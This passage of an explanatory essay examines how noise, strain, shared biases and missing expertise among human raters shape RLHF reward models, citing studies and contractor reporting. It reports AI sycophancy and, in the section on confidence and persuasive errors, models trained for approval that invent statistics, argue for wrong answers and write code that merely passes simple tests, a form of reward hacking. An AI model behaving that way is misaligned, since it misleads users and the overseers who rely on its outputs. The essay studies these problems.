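For q = 0.58 and β = 0.1, this is (0.58/0.42)¹⁰, or about 25. In the next table, the model starts out writing each answer half the time.

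| Ratings | Votes for the encouraging answer | Its lead in score | Its share after training, β = 1 | Its share after training, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All careful | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| Coin flips on 30% of pairs | 43% | −0.28 | 43% | 6% |
| Shortcut on 30% of pairs | 58% | 0.32 | 58% | 96% |

With β at 0.1, training almost undoes the harm from the coin flips, because the right answer is still ahead and training amplifies its remaining lead. Training also amplifies the shortcut's lead, so the model ends up encouraging nearly everyone.

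The factor of 25 is idealized and depends heavily on β. With β = 0.5, the setting in one experiment described below, the encouraging answer's odds would less than double and its share would be 66%. The starting model also matters. If it wrote the encouraging answer once for every thousand critical ones, multiplying the odds by 25 would raise that answer's share only to about 2.5%.

In practice, the reward model has to score many kinds of answer at once, so it won't reproduce the votes on every pair exactly. If raters use the shortcut only on some prompts, the reward model may learn it only weakly. Engineers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and later training on other data may weaken what it learned.

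Missing the optimum doesn't always make the effect smaller. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses pass-or-fail rewards for models that cannot represent the ideal mix of answers. When β is small, raising the average reward matters more than staying close to the starting model, so training tends towards a few high-scoring outputs. The paper presents this conclusion as a qualitative prediction. A café model that behaved this way might give every prospective owner much the same encouragement.

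### When random error does harm

The coin flips above make ratings less informative. They shrink the lead to a fraction η of its true size, so the company needs about 1/η² times as many ratings to detect it equally well. That is about twice as many at η = 0.7 and a hundred times as many at η = 0.1.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong preference labels harm a small model. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted between 5% and 50% of those preferences, and trained the small model on the results with DPO at β = 0.5. They counted how often the reward model rated the trained model's answers above the original model's when summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue.

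- Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points.
- Above 40%, another 10 points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45% the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels carried no information, it did slightly worse than the original.

This pattern fits the derivation. Each extra flipped label removes the same amount of signal, but going from 40% to 45% flipped labels removes half of the signal that is left. Random guessing alone would have to replace 80% of careful ratings to flip 40% of the labels, so random carelessness has to be severe before it ruins a model.

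Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise and found that the rate mattered, not the kind. One flipped labels at random, another made more mistakes on close calls, and the last added a random error to each answer's score. But none of the three favoured one type of answer, as a habit shared by raters can. You can't tell from the noise rate whether raters share such a habit. If they flip a coin on 30% of pairs, 15% of the labels will be wrong. The same share will be wrong if they instead pick the longer answer on those pairs and it is the worse one half the time, but those errors would all teach the model to write longer answers.

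A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help, and sometimes hurt. Removing pairs with a confidence below 80% helped when errors fell on close calls, even though it discarded over half the data. It had no effect when labels were flipped at random. The confidence scores came from the same large model that defined the correct answers, so a company without such a model should expect less benefit.

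Later work shows that random errors hinder the learning of some preferences more than others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model can keep its error rate near zero despite many random errors in the feedback if it represents preferred and rejected answers in clearly different ways. If it represents them similarly, it needs far more data.

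Im and Li tested this on Llama models with statements about two attitudes. The models separated the statements about "acausal trades", an idea from decision theory, more clearly than those about wanting to remove safety precautions. As more labels were flipped, accuracy began to fall steadily on the safety statements before it did on the acausal trade statements. The smallest model, which separated both sets least, was also the least robust to flipped labels. So noise that favours neither answer may still prevent a model from learning subtle distinctions while it learns obvious ones. A model may find it much easier to recognize a friendly answer than one that takes the missing rent into account, though these experiments didn't test that.

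Random errors can also distort the values a model learns when raters' effort depends on what they are reading. Raters may skim pairs that are long or technical, or look away from distressing ones. Suppose the better response depends on tone in short pairs and on accuracy in long ones, and careful raters care equally about both. Raters choose at random when they are careless, which happens far more often on the long pairs.

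| | Short pairs: friendlier answer | Long pairs: more accurate answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful raters who prefer it | 75% | 75% |
| Pairs rated carefully | 90% | 30% |
| Votes it receives | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Lead in score | 0.97 | 0.30 |

With careful ratings, both leads would have been 1.10, but the reward model now gives friendliness about three times as much weight as accuracy. If it adds the two scores, it will predict that 66% of people prefer a friendly but inaccurate answer to an accurate but unfriendly one, although careful raters would have split evenly. With β = 0.1, a model that started out writing both equally often would end up writing the friendly one more than 99% of the time.

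The distortion in this example arises because raters were careless about accuracy more often than about tone, even though no careless vote favoured friendliness. The reward model still scores the better answer higher on both kinds of pair, so a test that counts only correct rankings of such pairs would not detect the distortion. It appears when friendliness and accuracy conflict, as in the café answers.

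Whether raters' effort varies this way is less certain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement and that fatigue makes ratings of complex answers inconsistent. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure effort. They estimate the share of suspect labels in five public datasets, using software that flags labels that are unlikely under a statistical model. The estimates run from 1.4% to 47.8%, with 39.0% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Im and Li cite a lower figure for the same dataset, 25–30%. Some of the flagged labels may be honest minority opinions, so these figures don't directly measure carelessness.

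Pan and colleagues also deliberately flipped labels, trained reward models on the resulting data, and used those reward models to train language models for safety. Their method, which compares ratings of similar items and ignores those that don't fit, produced safer models than ordinary training in all six comparisons. Most gains were small, and the largest was from 0.217 to 0.268 on one benchmark. This is evidence that noise in ratings can affect a finished model's behaviour, but they didn't compare these models with one trained on the original labels, so the full effect of the noise remains unclear.

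They warn that their method may fail if errors resemble the patterns in good data. A shortcut shared by many raters could produce such errors. If 58% of ratings favour encouraging answers across many similar prompts, the ratings that don't fit the pattern are those favouring criticism, and in the earlier example all of those came from careful raters. A consistency filter might then remove the best ratings and keep those that reflect the shortcut.

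### Raters under strain

A rater might read every word and still judge differently after a week of distressing material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain can change a rater's state (their mood, attention and emotional control) and therefore their ratings. They use the term "rater state confound" for a label that reflects this state instead of a stable judgement of the answers.

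Their derivation has the same form as the one for shortcuts. If raters make a fraction f of the ratings under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the recorded probability becomes

$$q = p + f\delta$$

The shortcut is an extreme case in which careless raters always choose the encouraging answer. With f = 0.3 and δ = 0.6, the formula again gives 58%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use smaller values, with strain affecting a fifth of the ratings and shifting preferences by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and the favoured answer scores about 0.12 higher than the other. At β = 0.1, that difference would multiply its odds by 3.3 and raise its share from 50% to 77%. Their values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity.

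This shift survives averaging if strain pushes raters' judgements the same way, even if the raters don't influence each other. Correlation between raters causes a separate problem, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate with a formula from survey statistics. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. When preferences are really split evenly, the measured split would then typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters. So if everyone on a team had the same bad week, their errors could noticeably skew one batch of data, even if such errors average out in the long run. The correlation among RLHF raters is also unknown.

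The hypothesis predicts that strained raters should prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions, and are slow to offer suggestions. A model trained on their ratings should write this way mainly for people who are distressed, lonely or grieving, and much less for someone asking a factual question. A company that wanted a warm chatbot might instead make it warmer on every topic. The hypothesis also predicts fewer refusals when a user's message falls between a plea for support and a safety risk, and a stronger preference for validation as raters see more disturbing content. Testing that last prediction requires companies' private records of who rated what and when.

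The direction of the slant is the weakest part of the argument. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk infer it from psychological theories about attachment and about how people use their feelings as evidence. It seems just as possible that someone who has read accounts of abuse all day becomes numb, or impatient with emotional language. If strained raters react in different ways, their shifts may partly cancel out.

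The framework has not yet been tested on data. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers sort through violent or abusive material. There is much less public evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Some of them also see prompts about self-harm or violence, however, and vendors may move workers between the two jobs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study that would send 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, each from a different stage of its training. They would check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and whether the style changes between versions. The study can't show that strained raters caused any change, particularly since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu 3. To test for a cause, they suggest a controlled experiment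 that compares people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. That experiment would need ethical review because it could harm participants who have experienced trauma.

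## Evidence that models acquire their raters' biases

A bias that raters share can change a model's values only if the reward model learns it and training then reinforces it. Researchers have looked for this effect in chatbots' tendencies to agree with the user, write long or heavily formatted answers, sound confident, defend wrong answers persuasively, and overuse words such as "delve". Most studies cover only part of this process, and they seldom show why the raters judged as they did.

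### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it affirms what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after it made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

The main evidence linking sycophancy to raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023), which analysed HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons made by workers Anthropic hired. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and others found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training with a model of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The 2026 paper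 also cites later work in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, or endorsed either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they were given.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that the preference for agreement remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. They work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. The model must already sometimes agree with the user and sometimes correct them, because training barely changes its behaviour on questions where it nearly always corrects the user. Agreement then becomes more common if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Strong training gives most weight to the very top scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections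 score higher on average.

Under mild training, whether a model becomes sycophantic depends on whether answers that agree with a user's mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it. These scores depend on how raters vote between the two, and strong preferences affect them more than slight ones. Suppose raters compare ten such pairs. In nine of them, 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous, only 1% do. The agreeing answers win nine of the ten pairs and 54% of all votes, yet their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of the correcting answers. A mild, common preference for agreement therefore needn't produce a sycophantic model if raters reject agreement firmly enough in a few cases.

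Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer or asked if the model was sure of its first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

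They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When there were more answers to choose from, the winning answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. This is good evidence for the third premise, that training picks up a bias and strengthens it. But the same reward models scored correction higher on most questions, so training a model to maximise their scores would make it more truthful on those questions.

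Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture but haven't tested. If they are right, a paid stranger would be a better judge of the café answers than the would-be owner, and a company that replaced its hired raters with its users' thumbs-up clicks would make its model more sycophantic.

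Users also rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) reports that when people consult a model about a decision, their feedback at the end of the conversation often misrepresents how useful the advice was. Training on that feedback systematically pulled models away from people's goals. Even raters who are well paid and have enough time can make this mistake.

### Length, lists and vague answers

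Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of reward models with those of people. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For a question about the health benefits of exercise, for instance, the sycophantic version praised the user's "insightful question".

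People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair. Four public reward models scored the same kinds of pairs, and their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time because they favored the exaggerated versions much more than people did.

The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of the pairs. The models' preference for lists isn't a distortion if a company wants its model to follow popular taste.

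The result for sycophancy is harder to interpret. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but their choices differed on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Random choices would differ on 50%, so the reward models had learned roughly how often people prefer sycophantic responses but little about when they prefer them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for these preferences in the training data. All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, the answer with the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models' preferences were much stronger. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the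 reward models and −0.12 for people.

This suggests that training a reward model can turn a slight bias in the data into a strong one, even before anyone uses the reward model to train a language model. It doesn't show that paid raters caused the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in the sample as human, but the dataset is a combined one, and the bias could have come from any of its parts.

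The participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment liked jargon less than the training data would suggest. The researchers think jargon may be easier to notice when little else differs between the answers. Working conditions may also have contributed. Participants were paid $15 an hour, had to write a reason for each choice and judged at most three pairs per study. This gave them good reason to read closely, which the people who labelled the training data may not have had. The results are consistent with either explanation.

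A bias towards length can arise without paid raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Singhal and others with a reward model that had learned from volunteers' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A language model trained to score highly on it wrote longer answers of lower quality.

### Confidence and persuasive errors

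A confident tone can make mistakes harder to notice. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), as evidence that people often approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive. If raters do this consistently, a reward model trained on their ratings should learn to give confident answers high scores.

RLHF doesn't always make a model more confident, however. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. Neither the Llama model's stated confidence nor its accuracy on factual questions changed. The experiment covered only one model and one reward model, but it shows that a model doesn't always acquire the weaknesses of the raters who help train it.

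Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to persuade people of wrong answers. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs. People judged output from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong output that people accepted, before and after |
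| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | A model of judgements by people with no time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try. The judges don't seem to have been careless. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes before and after the models' training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less.

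The hurried raters in this study only judged the finished models, and their verdicts played no part in training. In one setting, the reward came from people who had as much time as they wanted. The study therefore doesn't show that hurried raters teach models to mislead. At most, it shows that people with limited time fail to notice a problem that came from somewhere else.

The findings are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that these made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training for approval gives a model an incentive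 to mislead people. The results of the other experiments may or may not hold after the same corrections, so the figures in the table are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Did African English give us "delve"?

After chatbots became popular, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" suddenly became much more common in scientific writing. One theory is that these words are more common in the English spoken by outsourced raters, who therefore prefer answers that use them. A Guardian column in April 2024 had the headline "How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the theory as speculation that follow-up work has not substantiated.

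They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2: a base version that had only been pretrained, and a version that had also received later training, including DPO. Each version read the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote a continuation. The later version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base version and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often, though the second figure is uncertain because the base version used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The later version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more than the human authors had.

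So this habit probably doesn't come from pretraining alone. But Meta had also trained the later version to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause because none of these steps is known to make models overuse words.

To test whether raters prefer the words that the later version of Llama favoured, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. About 90% were from Africa, and pay averaged $15 an hour. Each participant saw pairs of abstracts that Llama had written from the same notes. The abstracts in each pair were similar in length and content, but one contained many more of the favoured words. Juzek and Ward had already removed any abstract containing the best-known "AI words", so participants did not judge "delve" itself.

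Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call the result highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20. They also fitted a model that accounts for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, which gives the same estimate. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. The paper reports very high significance for this model because it tests the estimate against zero instead of 50%.

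A further problem is the word "nuanced", whose use had risen more than that of any other word. When it appeared in one of the abstracts, participants chose the abstract with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to do in their earlier study of 201 people in India, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). That could be a recent reaction to AI writing, in which case raters may have liked the word when Meta collected its data. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a new test.

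Even a solid preference among these participants wouldn't show that African English was responsible, because the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. One is that raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may be speeding up a change that younger people started. The other explanation is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

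The skimming explanation would link word choice to working conditions, since hurried raters need a quick way to choose, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. That makes sense in a study of preferences, but it removed the people whose choices would best show what careless raters do.

### Pretraining, AI judges and ordinary users

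Some of these habits may begin in pretraining. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend to be more sycophantic, which raters' preferences alone wouldn't explain. Comparing the same model before and after each training stage is the best way to separate the effects of pretraining from later influences. Such comparisons suggest that later training contributes to both sycophancy and word choice. The sycophancy comparison is more informative about RLHF because the earlier version of the model had already learned to follow instructions.

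Some of the bias that people blame on raters could come from AI judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A company that replaced its raters with such judges might get a more sycophantic model.

Shapira and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They trace sycophancy to human preferences and see this as support for feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by models. Both conclusions could be right, because an AI judge with a clear rule against endorsing false claims might do better than people, while one asked only to pick the better answer might do worse. Human raters may also be partly responsible for an AI judge's preference for flattery, since their earlier ratings may have helped to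 train it.

Many of these preferences could be common among people generally, not just hired raters. A reward model trained on feedback from Stack Exchange volunteers favoured longer answers, and careful participants liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2025 OpenAI account that attributes a decline in a model's behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals. Such signals needn't come from hired raters, since companies also train on feedback from users.

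None of these studies isolates the effect of pay:

| Study | Whose preferences or judgements | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and others | Anthropic's hired workers | Not varied |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Participants in the US and UK | About $15 an hour for those who judged sycophancy, length, lists and jargon |
| Juzek and Ward | Participants mostly in Africa | $15 an hour on average |
| Wen and colleagues | Freelancers and students, after training | Bonuses for accuracy |
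| Singhal and others | Stack Exchange voters | None |

Comparing rows wouldn't isolate the effect of pay, because the people and tasks also differ. The Stack Exchange result shows that low pay isn't necessary for a length bias. Pay could still matter, since people who like longer answers when they read carefully might choose them even more often if low pay led them to skim.

No experiment has yet compared how people on different pay schemes rate the same answers. The rewritten pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would suit such an experiment. Because each pair exaggerates one feature, the results would show which way raters err as well as how often.

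### Correcting the reward model

A company that knows which bias its reward model has can try to correct the model without changing how it pays or manages raters. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common during training, and prove that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce.

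To apply this penalty, the company has to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Detecting endorsement can be difficult, because an answer may endorse a belief through what it leaves out. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact correction, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

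Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They found pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, while scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose for the two features where the reward models hadn't favoured the exaggerated version more than people did, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. An engineer who assumes that a reward model overrates flattery can therefore make it agree with people less.

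Removing one bias can also push training towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their experiment with the small Llama model, they subtracted points for each token (a word or piece of a word) to discourage long answers. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on trivia questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Without the penalty, training had caused none of these changes.

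This is probably because a model can shorten an answer by leaving out expressions of uncertainty, and reward models tend to score the shorter answer as more confident. Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length might therefore favour endorsement in some systems, although it had no reliable effect on sycophancy in their training experiment.

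Standard tests can miss this because they score a fixed set of answers, whereas training changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a corrected reward model's test results can be exactly the same for four different starting models, even though training leads to a different outcome for each. One improves without picking up a new bias, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third picks up a new bias without improving, and the last gets worse because the correction went too far. Even a test based on the true quality of every answer in the fixed set couldn't distinguish these cases.

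Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve reported better results under training or answer selection but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen didn't measure quality at that stage. None provided enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without side effects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers a model gives after training, and repeating the check with at least two starting models. This check can still miss a new bias in a feature it doesn't measure.

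*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that corrects several biases together by editing only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The method learns how features such as length and confidence appear in that representation. For each new dataset, it then reduces the influence of the features that affect scores most. On a test set built from pairs of answers where style conflicts with people's preferences, one reward model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

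Liu, Miao and their co-workers went beyond testing the edited reward model and trained language models against it. They report less unnecessary length and sycophancy, with comparable quality. However, another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the results, so people might not see the same improvement. The method also corrects only features that engineers list in advance. If raters had favoured answers with practical next steps because those were quicker to judge than a café's budget, the edit would not correct that preference unless engineers had listed it.

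## Claimed expertise and tested expertise

Engineers can correct a reward model only for biases they already know about, so a company may prefer to buy better ratings. It can hire doctors to judge medical answers and lawyers to judge legal ones. A doctor should notice a wrong dose that the café rater would miss. But many medical questions also involve values, and a medical degree is much weaker evidence that someone can settle the value questions.

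### Four things people call expertise

Suppose a 79-year-old woman with failing kidneys tells a chatbot that she has decided against dialysis, and that her daughter is begging her to reconsider. She asks what will happen to her and whether she is being selfish. A company pays a physician to choose between two possible answers. The accepting answer treats the decision as hers, describes what her last months may be like, and suggests palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. The urging answer says that dialysis could give her more time with her daughter and presses her to try it for a few weeks before she decides.

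The physician's licence, which might lead people to call her an expert, shows that she passed her examinations and is allowed to practise. She may still know little about kidneys if, for example, she is a dermatologist who last saw a dialysis patient as a student.

They might instead mean that she knows the subject. A kidney specialist can tell whether either answer misstates how long people of this age live with and without dialysis, and a dialysis nurse without a medical degree may be able to as well.

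Judging answers is a separate skill from subject expertise. The rater has to read two long texts, apply the company's instructions, and notice what is missing. For example, the accepting answer never mentions that the woman can change her mind later. A careful editor might notice that omission, while a skilled clinician who skims will miss it.

Finally, "expert" can suggest that someone has the standing to settle a question of value. A physician's knowledge helps a patient think about whether a few more months of life are worth having if she spends much of them attached to a machine. But it doesn't entitle the physician to answer for her, or to decide how hard a chatbot should push everyone else in her position. Coyne would give that sort of authority only to a group that represents the public, which physicians don't.

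The label doesn't record why a physician preferred an answer. She might pick the answer urging treatment because the other one gets the prognosis wrong, which is the kind of judgment the company paid for. She might also pick it because she has spent her career keeping people alive. In an invented example where 70% of physicians preferred it for that second reason and patients were evenly divided, a reward model trained on the physicians' choices would score it about 0.85 higher than the other answer, instead of scoring the two equally. Physicians might just as well lean the other way after seeing treatment go on too long. In either case, hiring specialists can replace a bias shared by other raters with one shared by specialists.

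### How raters show what they know

A vendor that needs a kidney specialist can ask applicants for a CV, interview them, set them a test or give them some trial comparisons, each of which gives evidence of something different.

A CV or licence is evidence that an applicant holds a credential, provided the applicant is the person named on it. An interview tests how well someone talks about the subject, whether a person or a program conducts it. A test with known answers comes closer to measuring knowledge, but an applicant taking it at home can ask a chatbot. Trial comparisons are most like the job, but to mark them the vendor has to decide which answer was better, and for the dialysis question that means taking a side.

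Specialist work pays so well that remote applicants have a reason to exaggerate their expertise. Mechanical Turk workers have lied on screening questions for much less money. Someone who falsely claims to be a physician and guesses adds random error to the ratings. Someone who copies a chatbot's choices is more dangerous, because he will probably pass the test, and the chatbot's preferences will then be recorded as a physician's.

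A vendor may also advertise that it accepts only a small share of applicants. This figure says little about the people it accepts, because it depends so heavily on who applies. Suppose a screening process accepts 60% of good judges and 10% of everyone else, and the vendor advertises more widely without attracting any more good judges:

| | Narrow advertising | Wide advertising |
| --- | --- | --- |
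| Applicants | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Good judges among them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good judges accepted | 600 | 600 |
| Others accepted | 900 | 4,900 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 11% |
| Share of accepted raters who are good judges | 40% | 11% |

The vendor now looks more selective even though its workforce is much worse. A buyer would learn more from the share of accepted raters who later do well on real work.

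Workers' accounts of one large contractor suggest that expertise can be loosely defined. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted a Guardian investigation based on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. GlobalLogic divides raters into generalists and better-paid "super raters", who include smaller groups of specialists. The workers said that most early recruits were teachers, while others were writers, people with master's degrees in fine arts, or physicists with doctorates. The number of super raters grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000. One experienced writer trained for less than a week before she began editing and rating answers.

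Teachers and writers may be very good at judging whether an explanation is clear, but a buyer can't tell from the title of super rater whether someone can check the next prompt, which might be about tax or tumours. The title also doesn't protect the person's job. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which relays a September 2025 WIRED report, says that many of those laid off were super raters with master's degrees or doctorates. If people learn to judge answers by doing it, their replacements would start with the same degrees but less of the skill.

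### Raters working outside their field

Even a well-chosen specialist is useful only on prompts in their field. Until December 2024, Google's contract raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the critical expertise to rate it. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question reaching a rater with no scientific background.

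The rule on skipping prompts then changed, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays TechCrunch's report on internal guidance. Raters were told, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping hadn't been to pass the prompt to someone better able to judge it.

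Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that the new wording needn't affect Gemini's accuracy because raters assess only what they understand. That is a reasonable defence if the company collects separate scores for each aspect of an answer, since a rater who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer is badly organized. The defence is weaker if the rater has to choose one answer overall, because she will then base her choice on the parts she understands.

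Suppose one answer about a heart drug is accurate and the other is wrong but easier to read. Specialists choose the accurate answer 90% of the time, while other raters, who can judge only the writing, choose it 20% of the time. If specialists supply 40% of the ratings, the accurate answer wins 48% of the votes (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%). It would have won 90% if the other raters had skipped the pair, and 66% if they had chosen at random. The note about missing expertise could solve this, but only if someone uses it to discount the rating, and it's unclear from the reports whether anyone does.

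Casilli reposted workers' accounts of the following months. In one, a super rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, including recent ones about astrophysics and mathematics. He said he had "no knowledge" of either subject, but his instructions were to check the accuracy, not just rate the parts he understood. Another worker had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Because she was adding information instead of comparing answers, a mistake would be a false statement rather than a bad rating.

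Time limits make such assignments harder. One of the raters said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Raters who don't know the field have to look up claims that an expert might immediately recognize as wrong, and they are more likely to settle for whichever answer sounds right.

These accounts are good evidence that raters judged material outside their competence, but weaker evidence that Gemini learned from those judgments. Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google does report training Gemini on human-preference data, but other people may have supplied it. Even ratings that a company uses only for measurement can affect which version of a model it releases.

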